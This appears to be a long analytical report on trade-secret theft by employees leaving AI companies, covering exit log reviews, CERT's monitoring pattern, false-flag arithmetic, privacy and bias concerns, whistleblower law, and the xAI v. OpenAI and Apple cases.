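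AI companies had pressed for the change. In September, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders. They wanted an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*. British start-ups and investors also complained that California's ban on non-competes gives companies there an advantage in hiring.

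Limiting non-competes alone might achieve less than the founders hope. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use more garden leave instead, which would cost them more in salaries but keep people away from rivals just as effectively. Burnham has said he will also act on long notice periods. If Parliament limits those, garden leave will get shorter too, because it can't outlast the notice period.

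## Reviewing what a leaver has already copied

Restricting access when an employee gives notice cannot undo earlier copying like Ding's or Levandowski's. An exit review is meant to find such copies while the employer can still question the person who made them.

### The steps of a review

The review starts when human resources records the resignation and tells the people who read the security logs. They should preserve the leaver's logs and mailbox the same day, because many systems delete old records automatically.

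A reviewer then searches the records of file transfers during the look-back window. The transfers may include copies to USB drives, emails to outside addresses, uploads to personal storage, large downloads from code repositories and print jobs. The reviewer picks out anything that looks unusual for the leaver's job.

A reviewer can rarely tell from the log alone whether an unusual transfer was theft. According to InformIT's extract from CERT's book, insiders who steal intellectual property usually take material they use in their normal work, during office hours and with permission to open it. The reviewer therefore has to ask the leaver's manager, or whoever is responsible for the files, whether there was a work reason for each transfer. Asking both is safer, since the manager may be a friend of the leaver or may be planning to join the same company.

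The employer also collects laptops, phones and drives, and copies their contents before anyone wipes them for the next user. If the employee gets a device back after it is examined, the examination will miss anything copied later. CERT's guide to managing insider risk (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes a chemical manufacturer that examined a departing scientist's laptop as a matter of routine and then returned it to him. The next day he copied more than 500 documents from it to an external drive.

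The manufacturer noticed, and confronted him a few days later. He admitted using the drive but denied doing anything else. Investigators then found the documents on his personal computer and evidence that he had sent information to a personal email account. People may admit only what they think the employer already knows, so an interviewer learns more by asking what company files they have, and where, before revealing what the logs show.

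The leaver signs the termination certificate last, so that it can name any files and accounts the review has found. Gardner and colleagues also recommend checking activity for at least 30 days after departure, which could reveal access the leaver still has. They advise telling the remaining staff that the person has left, without giving the reason. A message like that might have stopped Apple's engineers from sending Chang Liu technical questions six weeks after his last day.

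### CERT's pattern for departing insiders

*A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) presents CERT's version of the procedure as a "pattern", a reusable template that an organisation adapts to its own systems. The pattern divides the work among three groups, with advice from lawyers.

| Who acts | Before anyone resigns | After notice |
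|---|---|---|
| Human resources | Gets employees to accept monitoring and the company's ownership of its material; tracks who can open the most valuable files | Tells IT about the departure; plans the response; raises any findings at the exit interview |
| Data owners, who decide who may see particular files | Identify and label critical material | Help decide how to respond to suspicious access |
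| IT staff or software | Keep logs for at least 30 days, where the employee cannot alter them | Closely monitor the leaver's access to critical material and report anything suspicious |

Much of the work comes before notice, since a review can search only the logs that already exist.

The pattern focuses on large downloads to laptops or removable media, and on email to competitors or personal accounts. Its sample search for log software finds people whose accounts the company has just disabled, then lists every email over 50,000 bytes they sent outside the company in the previous 30 days.

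The authors call that threshold "somewhat arbitrary". At 40 bytes a line, it equals about 1,250 lines of code, so it would catch a fairly short program, but also a holiday photograph or a CV. The sample search uses a disabled account as the sign that someone is leaving, so at a company that closes accounts on the last day, it would probably run too late for the exit interview. The authors chose this signal because security staff could not always learn from personnel systems who was leaving. A company whose system does pass on resignations could run the search on the day an employee gives notice.

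CERT's recommended review window has grown. The 2012 pattern uses 30 days, and CERT's Dawn Cappelli gave the same figure in an older Silicon UK article, which advised checking removable media and email logs. Moore and colleagues argued for 60 days based on their 2013 test. By 2021, Gardner and colleagues recommended at least 30 days, or 90 if the employer has the data.

It is still unclear how well the review works. In 2012 its designers knew of no organisation using it outside a laboratory, and in 2013 they still knew of no attempt to do so. They said trials are difficult because insider theft is rare and closer scrutiny could lead to false accusations. Nobody appears to have published a measured detection rate since.

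Reviews have caught some departing employees, but the following cases don't show how often that happens. InformIT's extract describes an employer whose routine audit of encrypted web traffic showed that an employee who had resigned had sent source code to a foreign server four times. Another company noticed that a researcher had downloaded many proprietary documents before leaving, and police arrested him before he could move them to his new employer's network.

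### Why many flags are false

Suppose 200 people leave a company each year, and its review flags 80% of those who take material and 10% of those who don't. Both rates are invented to show how the results depend on the share of leavers who take material.

| Result | If 12% take something | If 2% take something |
|---|---|---|
| People who took something | 24 | 4 |
| Correct flags | 19 | 3 |
| False flags | 18 | 20 |
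| Takers missed | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that a flagged person took something | 52% | 14% |

The same review is right about half the time in one company and one time in seven in the other. The lower result seems realistic based on Netskope's figures, in which a rule that flagged every "flight risk" employee who moved data to a personal cloud application would have been right about 13% of the time.

When theft is rarer, reviewers find far fewer thieves, but their workload falls much less. If an analyst spends one hour on each leaver and ten more resolving each flag, the company needs about 570 hours a year when 12% of leavers take something and about 430 when 2% do. Both totals are roughly a quarter to a third of one person's working year, but the time spent per thief found is 30 hours at the higher rate and 134 at the lower.

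Even a 134-hour review could be worth paying for. At $100 an hour, it would cost $13,400. InformIT reports a median actual loss of $337,000 in CERT's theft cases, so the review would pay for itself if finding someone who took data saved about 4% of that amount. However, cases that reach court probably involve larger losses than typical ones, and finding a copy does not always prevent the loss.

If 2% of leavers take something, these numbers mean that six out of seven people the review flags did nothing wrong. The employer should therefore begin by asking the person about a specific transfer, and should not withhold pay or contact the new employer because of a flag alone.

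Reducing false flags improves the results more than catching the last few thieves. In the 2% case, even perfect detection would leave 20 false flags and four true ones. If managers and data owners could instead explain 80% of the false flags, and wrongly excused 10% of the true ones, about four false flags and three true ones would remain. Talking to the manager may therefore improve accuracy more than better detection software would, if the manager is honest and remembers the work.

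### How far back to search

Based on the curve CERT published in 2013, a review would have to cover about 78 days to include 80% of last thefts. To detect 80%, the reviewer would also have to recognise every theft in that period, so the example's 80% detection rate is optimistic for a 30-day search.

A longer window finds more thefts but also produces more false flags. The table assumes that each 30 days of records takes an hour to read and has a separate 10% chance of producing a false flag. The 600-day window in the table is long enough to include Ding's first upload.

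| Window | Last thefts inside it, on CERT's curve | Innocent leavers flagged, out of 196 | Hours to read the logs of 200 leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 46% | 20 | 200 |
| 60 days | 71% | 37 | 400 |
| 90 days | 84% | 53 | 600 |
| 600 days | Almost all | 172 | 4,000 |

A 600-day search of everyone would occupy more than two full-time analysts and flag nearly nine out of ten innocent people. In practice, false flags would probably be less evenly spread than this estimate assumes, because someone who regularly sends files to a personal account would trigger one in every period. Even so, a reviewer who reads far enough back will find something odd in almost anyone's records.

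Storing transfer logs costs much less than reviewing them. If the company's logs grow by 50 gigabytes a day, 600 days of logs take up 30 terabytes, and storing them would cost $750 a month at an assumed price of $25 per terabyte. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2013 that software can record activity at little cost, but people have to do much of the reviewing.

An employer can therefore keep logs for a long time and normally read only the recent ones. If nobody can explain a transfer, the reviewer searches the older ones too. Extending the search from 90 days to 600 would take 170 hours for ten leavers, compared with 3,400 for all 200.

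One confirmed transfer is a good reason to search earlier dates and other channels, because people who take something have often done so before or by another route. InformIT's extract describes an organisation that noticed a contractor emailing its material to a personal account. It investigated and found far more, including that the contractor was helping a former employee start a competing business.

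This approach still misses someone who stopped copying long before leaving. A 90-day search would not have covered Ding's main series of uploads, and would have led to it only through the later upload that Google had already noticed. CERT's 2012 pattern also acknowledges that employees might learn the length of the window and copy before it starts. It predicts that the review would deter as many people as it made stealthier, but offers no data for this. Employers could make the window harder to plan around by keeping its exact length confidential and occasionally, at random, searching further back.

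### What a signed certificate is worth

A termination certificate does not stop someone determined to keep files, and both Ding and Li allegedly signed false statements. If every leaver signs, including the thieves, a signature does not change the 2% chance that a particular leaver took something.

A certificate is more useful with honest people, who may remember a forgotten backup if the form lists personal drives, cloud accounts and phones. They are much less likely to remember it if the only question is whether they have "returned all company property".

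The signed certificate is also evidence. A former employee who stated in it that a particular account held no company files will find it harder to claim later that they did not realise the files were there. The employer can use the false statement to argue that the person meant to keep them. If the certificate includes a promise to return files or allow an inspection, the employer may be able to sue over that promise without first proving that the files were trade secrets.

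Leavers who are told on a form to delete everything immediately may destroy the only record of what they had and where they sent it. The employer should instead ask them to report the files and wait for instructions, so that it can copy them before they are deleted.

Some people will refuse to sign, perhaps because a lawyer or new employer advised them not to. The confidentiality agreement they signed when they joined still applies. Gardner and colleagues recommend reaffirming such agreements when people leave, which reminds them of duties they already have. An employer should not treat a refusal as proof of theft, though it is a reason to finish the log review promptly.

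The certificate does the most harm when an employer accepts it instead of checking. The employer should search the logs first, because that search doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

### Privacy

Reviewing a leaver's file transfers and devices can expose medical letters, messages to a union or applications for other jobs. To address this, CERT recommends that employers obtain consent to monitoring as a condition of employment. CERT designed its 2012 pattern for American employers and warned organisations elsewhere to check that it is lawful and acceptable in their own country.

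Employees' consent carries less weight in Europe, where regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances. Gardner and colleagues note that this right could apply when someone has left and the employer's insider risk programme no longer needs their data. The right conflicts with keeping every employee's logs for years in case one of them is later found to have stolen data.

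The regulation has an exception for data needed for legal claims, which fits the records of a leaver with an unexplained transfer much better than those of colleagues whom nobody suspects. An employer can reduce the conflict by setting a fixed deletion date, logging file names and sizes instead of contents, and requiring a written reason before anyone opens the older logs. None of this guarantees that a particular review is lawful, and the rules differ between countries.

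Careless reviews can also create legal trouble for the employer. OpenAI accuses Apple of monitoring Liu's personal messages without authorisation, which Apple disputes. A reviewer who finds personal messages on a work laptop should stop reading unless a lawyer has approved going further.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

CERT's researchers advise employers not to examine foreign-born staff more closely than others, though cases like Ding's, which involved links to Chinese start-ups, could lead employers to do so. The 2012 pattern warns against choosing people for monitoring by ethnicity, gender or creed, and applies the same criteria to everyone who leaves. InformIT's extract notes that most of the thieves in CERT's cases were men, but advises readers to look at the positions most at risk instead of demographic characteristics.

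Reviewing some groups more strictly than others would also produce misleading results. Suppose 60 of the 200 leavers were born abroad, and 2% of both groups take something. If reviewers are more suspicious of the foreign-born group and flag 20% of its innocent members instead of 10%, that group will receive about 46% of the false flags despite being 30% of the leavers. Closer scrutiny would probably also catch more of its actual thieves, so the company's records would seem to show a difference in theft rates that doesn't exist.

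Using the same rule for everyone does not completely solve the problem. CERT's pattern suggests that employers could narrow the email search by the country code in the recipient's address. This filter doesn't mention ethnicity, but it would flag many people who write to relatives abroad. The conversation with the manager can also be biased, because a manager may accept "I was backing up my work" from one employee and not from another.

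An employer can base the search on how sensitive the files are and hide the leaver's name from the analyst who makes the first selection. Once a year, it can also compare how often leavers in different groups are wrongly flagged, although with only about 20 wrong flags, a large difference could be due to chance. A foreign connection, such as an undisclosed job with a competitor abroad, is still relevant once a reviewer has found evidence of it, but a person's birthplace is not such evidence.

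### People who leave with safety concerns

Exit procedures can also silence people who think their employer is doing something dangerous. The best-known example in AI concerns Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

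An exit review does not need a non-disparagement agreement, which can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. A termination certificate concerns company files, but if an employer presents both documents at the same meeting and makes equity depend on the signature, employees have good reason to distrust the whole procedure.

In a log search, an employee collecting evidence of a danger can look the same as one stealing data, because both may copy internal documents to a personal account shortly before leaving. The same logs may also show who contacted a regulator or a journalist.

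The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality contracts with staff, either directly or by referring to a policy that explains it. An employer that omits this notice from an employee's contract cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

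The immunity does not cover disclosure to the press, and it may not cover reports of a danger that involves no violation of the law. It protects disclosing a secret, but it is less clear whether it protects copying the material beforehand, and it does not excuse unlawful access to files. An employee could therefore be protected when telling an official what is in a document and still be sued for keeping a copy at home.

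California's SB 53 added protections for AI staff on 1 January 2026. Its main provision, section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw), forbids a "frontier developer" to adopt or enforce a contract that prevents covered employees from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, so a certificate signed on the last day cannot lawfully block those reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules.

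The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) sets a high threshold. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct by a model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

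LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the new protection for reporting dangers covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether that means a small safety team or much of the company. All employees are protected when they report violations of law, including SB 53 itself, to the government. Contractors have neither protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

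The law also applies to few companies. A frontier developer must have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In late January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples, and only OpenAI as "large", which also requires annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for safety reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to senior management every quarter. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company of that size, though an employee can also sue.

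In such a suit, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This gives developers a practical reason to review every leaver by the same rules, since a company that searched only a critic's files would struggle to prove it had another motive. Section 1107.1 refers to employees and does not say whether it protects someone who makes a report after leaving.

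An employer can lower the risk of silencing people without giving up the review. The certificate can state plainly that it does not restrict reports to officials or conversations with a lawyer. If flagged files concern safety, a lawyer outside the leaver's management chain can decide what happens next. The company can still ask a whistleblower to return its model code, but it should not use the exit interview to find out whom that person has contacted.

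In August 2026, federal whistleblower protection specifically for AI staff was still a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms, covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the proposals, argue that the proposed standard is considerably broader than California's.

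A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to a September report by Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its final wording, the bill could remove California's new protections. People leaving AI companies there would then depend heavily on how strong any federal replacement was.

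## What the law can recover after material has left

The more a company can recover in court, the less it needs to spend on prevention. In the calculation for cutting access at notice, the loss *L* is what remains after recovery. Suppose a lawsuit would recover half the loss. With $1 million at stake and half the copying done after notice, cutting access would prevent an average loss of $12,500 instead of $25,000, and would no longer cover its $15,000 cost. With $10 million at stake, the savings would still exceed the cost even if only a tenth of the copying came after notice.

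Recovering half looks optimistic for an AI company. A court can quickly order a former employee to hand over devices and files, but proving that a rival has used the files is much harder. xAI claimed that Li's files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of research, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, but xAI has twice failed to get its case against OpenAI past the first stage.

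### What the owner must prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner must show that it has a valid secret and took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent.

A company that received the secret from someone else, such as a new hire, is harder to sue. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) cites rulings that also require the owner to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the information was a trade secret and that the person who shared it had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty of confidentiality.

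The owner of a trade secret must show that it took reasonable measures to protect it, so its offboarding process becomes evidence. In an amended complaint against OpenAI in October 2025, xAI attached its confidentiality agreements and cited the termination certificates it asks departing employees to sign. According to Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm that has followed the case, xAI also said it restricted its model code to a small group, limited external transfers and monitored unusual downloads.

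Reasonable measures need not be perfect, because otherwise no victim of theft could sue. But a defendant can compare the employer's policy with what happened. Even with monitoring, xAI apparently took 17 days to notice Li's alleged upload. An employer has a stronger case if it has dated records showing that it closed accounts on time, collected laptops and followed up when someone would not sign.

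### What a court can order

A judge can order a former employee to return files, delete copies, list every place they stored them and submit devices for forensic inspection. Judge Lin's temporary order against Li required most of this five days after xAI sued. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows a judge to order material seized without warning its holder. This would prevent what xAI says Li did, which was to change a password after receiving its letter, though officers can seize a laptop more easily than a cloud account.

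Under the Act, a judge may not simply forbid someone to take a new job, and any conditions on the work must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. Lin tied Li's ban on generative AI work to the deletion of xAI's files.

An owner can also claim money for its loss and the defendant's gain, plus up to twice that amount in extra damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. A former employee can rarely pay for a loss of the size xAI describes, which is one reason to sue the new employer as well.

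A criminal investigation can slow this down. According to Li, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. He then invoked his right against self-incrimination when xAI asked about his devices and accounts. On 9 September 2025, Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning but could refuse individual questions.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It described the recruitment of at least eight of its staff as a "hiring spree" meant to obtain its secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit (2)* (2025).

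xAI's strongest allegations concerned Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture. It alleged that Fraiture accepted a job at OpenAI and then, on 31 July, copied source code from his work laptop to a personal device using AirDrop, Apple's short-range file transfer. By xAI's own account, he deleted the code while on garden leave, before he started at OpenAI on 2 September. xAI therefore had little basis for saying he had used the files there.

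The evidence about the other six was weaker. A finance executive had known xAI's data-centre plans and refused to sign a termination certificate. OpenAI replied that he had left over unlawful activity he saw at xAI, and that he had no contact with OpenAI until weeks later. Courthouse News Service reports that two others admitted keeping work chats on their own devices and later sharing that information with an unidentified third party. Another tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. The remaining two had simply changed jobs.

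Lin dismissed the amended complaint on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI three weeks to amend it again. She accepted that several people had taken confidential information at about the same time before leaving for OpenAI, and that two of them had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted messaging app. But she found no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to copy anything, as Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reports.

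An employer can be liable for what its staff do in their jobs, but Li and Fraiture were not yet working for OpenAI when they allegedly copied the files. Lin reasoned that if OpenAI were held responsible without any sign that it later used the material, a company could be sued whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from a previous job. She also wrote that "mere possession" of a trade secret is not misappropriation.

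Beck Reed Riden says the amended complaint alleged that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems. That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that xAI alleged no facts showing use. xAI probably made this allegation without supporting facts, and judges disregard unsupported allegations at this stage.

xAI's second attempt, filed in March, focused on a presentation it says Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, released that July, because it was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training that Li understood. OpenAI had already denied that the presentation took place.

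On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend. She wrote that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that nobody could infer from it that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal secrets. She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

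### Was xAI asked for too much?

xAI argued that it could not have evidence of encouragement until it was allowed to search OpenAI's records. That is a fair complaint. Anyone who wanted a recruit to bring files would be unlikely to put it in an email to the recruit's work address, and encrypted apps can delete messages automatically. The sequence xAI alleged is also suspicious. It said that OpenAI was dissatisfied with Li's presentation on 13 July, kept him waiting for more than a week, and offered him a job only after he had copied the code.

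But a recruiter would have contacted Li during those weeks anyway, and a two-week wait for an offer is ordinary. If that pattern were enough, any AI lab that lost staff to a rival could demand to search the rival's training records. xAI also had another source of evidence, since Lin had allowed it in September 2025 to begin seeking information from third parties in its suit against Li. In March she denied xAI a six-month pause to investigate OpenAI, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

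xAI's early success against Li also hurt its later case. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that because the restraining order helped keep Li out of OpenAI, xAI could not argue that he had used its files there. Keeping him out was probably still the right choice, because it is better to prevent a use than to be able to sue over it.

In some other states, xAI might have argued *inevitable disclosure*, the theory that someone in a very similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject this theory because it would work like a non-compete.

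The standard is difficult but not impossible to meet. In July 2025 Lin let Flexport, a logistics company, pursue a similar claim against a start-up, Freightmate. According to OpenAI's motion, Flexport alleged that a former employee still had its files and that Freightmate had quickly launched a product whose functions were similar to those of the stolen code.

xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July 2026, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The same day OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. For that it must show bad faith, which usually takes both a baseless claim and an improper motive. Losing twice is not enough.

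### Proving that a model contains a stolen method

Even if xAI had been allowed to continue, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. In older cases, owners often found signs of use in the rival's product. The table lists the signs that Beck Reed Riden collects and the likely difficulty of relying on each when the secret is a training method.

| Sign of use | Earlier case | Difficulty with a training method |
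|---|---|---|
| Implausibly fast development | WeRide's expert said a rival could not have built its self-driving abilities in ten weeks | Every leading lab improves quickly |
| Identical bugs | Autodesk alleged that a rival's software shared its oddities | The public sees the model, not the code that trained it |
| A telling design choice | WeRide's rival mounted its radar in the same unusual place | Few training choices are visible from outside |
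| Patents on the same ground | 3D Systems pointed to a rival's filings | A lab can keep the method secret instead |

Suppose a rival uses a stolen technique that reduces the computing needed for a given level of performance by a fifth. If ordinary progress halves the computing needed every eight months, the technique saves the rival about eleven weeks. An outsider could hardly distinguish that gain from the results of a good quarter's research, especially since the rival may not publish how much computing it used. Two labs may also discover the same technique independently, which is lawful.

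Beck Reed Riden attributes some of the difficulty to developers not fully understanding how their own models work. This seems the weaker part of its argument, because a lab may know exactly which code, data and settings it used to train a model even if it can't explain why the model gives a particular answer.

The best evidence is in the records of the lab accused of using the stolen material. A team that developed a method itself should have notes on failed attempts and smaller trials, whereas a stolen recipe might appear in the code nearly finished. Copied code is easier to identify than a copied idea because it may keep the same comments and mistakes. But the owner can see these records only if its lawsuit isn't dismissed first.

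The owner may also have to prove that the secret could not have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. In 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California overturned a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that the defendant had to prove the secrets could have been obtained in those ways (Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*). An owner would find this hard to prove for a training method that several labs are close to finding.

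Even if the former employer won, nobody could remove its training method from the rival's finished model. A judge could make the rival pay, or stop it from selling the model until it trained a new one, but a sales ban would be drastic if the method contributed only a small part of the result. If the companies settle, as Waymo and Uber did, the court doesn't have to choose a remedy.

### What a careful new employer does

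A company that hires from rivals can avoid much of this by keeping the rivals' files out. OpenAI says it tells employees it does not want third parties' confidential information, and requires every new hire to agree not to bring it in or use it. These measures, like a termination certificate, work mostly on honest people.

At the interview stage, a careful employer tells candidates in writing not to reveal confidential work, and its interviewers ask them to solve a new problem or discuss published research. Interviewers don't ask to see designs or prototypes from a candidate's current job. Apple accuses OpenAI's hardware chief of doing this at "show and tell" sessions. Recruiters use company accounts that keep messages, which protects the company if someone later accuses it of soliciting theft.

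Before the start date, the new employer asks whether the recruit still has any old work files, devices or synchronised accounts. Someone who does should not rush to delete them, since that can look like destroying evidence. A lawyer independent of the new employer can arrange their return. For the first few months, the company can block personal storage accounts on the new laptop, flag large imports of code and keep the person off the project closest to their old one. That last step limits the company's use of the experience it probably hired them for.

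When a former employer complains, the new employer preserves its records and asks which files are missing. OpenAI says its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI for such details before the suit and got no answer.

Because liability depends partly on what the new employer knew, a company may prefer not to check what a recruit brings with them. In one case that OpenAI cites, *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, a rival refused to confirm that it had screened a new hire accused of taking thousands of files, and the judge still dismissed the claim against it. But ignoring obvious warnings can give a company "reason to know", and finding a rival's code on a recruit's laptop costs a company much less than finding it in a product two years later. Checks also help only if someone acts on the results, and Uber bought Levandowski's company despite its investigators' report.

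### Whether prosecution deters

Some sentences for trade secret theft are severe. In 2022 a judge sentenced the chemist Xiaorong You to 14 years for crimes that included economic espionage and stealing formulas for BPA-free coatings. Klaus Pflugbeil received two years in December 2024 for conspiring to send an electric-vehicle company's trade secrets. The two best-known AI-related sentences were lighter. Ding received just under a year, and Levandowski received 18 months but was pardoned before he served any of it.

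Employers seem to handle most insider incidents internally, so people have less reason to fear those penalties. Prosecutors must also prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the owner would be harmed, which excludes much careless copying.

Levandowski's sentence in August 2020 evidently did not stop Ding, who began copying 21 months later. But nobody can count the engineers it did stop, so a list of convicted people is poor evidence that prosecution fails to deter theft. Prosecution probably has the most effect on people who plan ahead.

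Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for lack of evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. A conviction of Li would help xAI against Li but would not alone supply that evidence, although Beck Reed Riden suggests it would transform the case against OpenAI by establishing the theft.

Losing the new job may deter someone moving between AI labs more than a criminal sentence would, and it comes much sooner. Levandowski was sentenced more than four and a half years after his main download. Within six weeks of Li's alleged copying, a court had barred him from generative AI work at a competitor. OpenAI also withdrew its job offer to him.

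## Would these controls have changed the outcomes?

A court can act only after someone has made a copy, so an employer would much rather prevent the copying or detect it within days. One way to compare the controls is to consider how five well-documented departures would have turned out if the employer had done one thing differently.

### How the test works

The test changes one control at a time and keeps each person's conduct, including the dates, as the court papers describe it. A control *prevents* a copy if the person could not have made it with that control in place. A copy is *found earlier* if the employer would have learned of it sooner than it did. Every other result is *unchanged*, including cases where the employer already had the control.

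The controls work as follows:

- Cutting access at notice moves the employer's usual shutdown forward to the day of the resignation, along with any gaps in it.
- Complete revocation happens at the end of the last day, when the employer closes every account, session and key and recovers every device.
- An exit review covers all transfers from 30, 90 or 365 days before notice until the last day.

The test assumes that the logs survived, and that the reviewer finished immediately and recognised every suspicious transfer. The time gained in the last three columns is therefore an upper limit.

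| Leaver | Access cut at notice | Complete revocation on the last day | 30-day review | 90-day review | 365-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Found 3 days earlier |
| Levandowski | Unchanged | Unchanged | January files found up to 13 months earlier | Main download also found up to 13 months earlier | Adds at most a few files from October |
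| Li | Unchanged | Unchanged | Found 14 days earlier | Found 14 days earlier | Found 14 days earlier |
| Chang Liu | Unchanged | His own downloads prevented; a colleague's help unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Employee who returned to Apple | Last-day files prevented | Unchanged | Last-day files found one to four months earlier | Adds any other files from the period | All files found one to four months earlier |

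None of these controls would have prevented all the copying in any of the five cases. The reviews would have helped in more cases, but only by finding copies that already existed.

### Cutting access sooner

Ding, Levandowski and Li had all made their known copies before they resigned. If Google had cut Ding's access when he gave notice, he would have lost it three days earlier, but the Department of Justice describes no uploads during those three days.

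Closing Chang Liu's account earlier would probably have failed to cut off his access to the storage, just as the actual closure did. The authentication bug that Apple describes would presumably have left the storage open either way.

The exception is the unnamed employee who went from Apple to OpenAI and back. According to Egypt Independent's *OpenAI accuses former employee of leaking intel on AI device to Apple* (2026), OpenAI alleges that he sent the last file on his final day. He had presumably given notice by then, so ending his access when he gave notice would have stopped that transfer, but not any he made before resigning. OpenAI has not published dates for most of the files.

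Revoking all of the ex-employee's access at the end of his last day would have been too late. He sent some files just after midnight on 2 June in Singapore, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026). It was then about 9 a.m. on 1 June at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. If an employer always ended access at midnight San Francisco time, a departing employee in Singapore would keep it until 3 p.m. on the day after their last day.

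Cutting access when someone gives notice can also make it harder to recover devices. OpenAI has criticised Apple for escorting departing employees out immediately, saying this can leave them too little time to return equipment, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has rejected Apple’s allegations that former employees misappropriated trade secrets*. OpenAI has an interest in blaming Apple's procedures, but the point is reasonable. Someone escorted out at 10 a.m. can't hand over a laptop that is at home, so the employer has to arrange to collect it.

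### Closing every route on the last day

Google recovered Ding's laptop and phone a day before his stated last day, so revoking all his access would have added nothing. Revoking access would not have helped with Levandowski or Li either, because the files were allegedly already on their own devices or accounts.

Li's case shows that a company can follow a recognised standard for departures and still lose files. xAI says it has adopted the third revision of NIST's SP 800-171 as its security baseline. Following that standard's rules on departures perfectly on 1 August would not have affected what Li allegedly uploaded on 25 July.

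Complete revocation would have mattered most in Chang Liu's case, because Apple says he made all the downloads after he left. If Apple had ended his access to the storage and recovered his laptop on 22 January, he could not have downloaded the files with his account or that laptop.

If Apple did not know about the bug, as it says, it could not have put it on a checklist. But it could have set an alarm for any successful login by a former employee, whatever the cause. Such an alarm might have gone off on 9 February, when Liu allegedly found the storage open. It might also have gone off too often to be useful. OpenAI contends that former Apple employees commonly keep access without wanting it or knowing about it, and their devices might connect automatically.

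OpenAI's lawyers also argued that a worker accused of theft, presumably Liu, was trying to help a former colleague at Apple, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). If they are right, revoking access would still have stopped the downloads but prevented much less harm.

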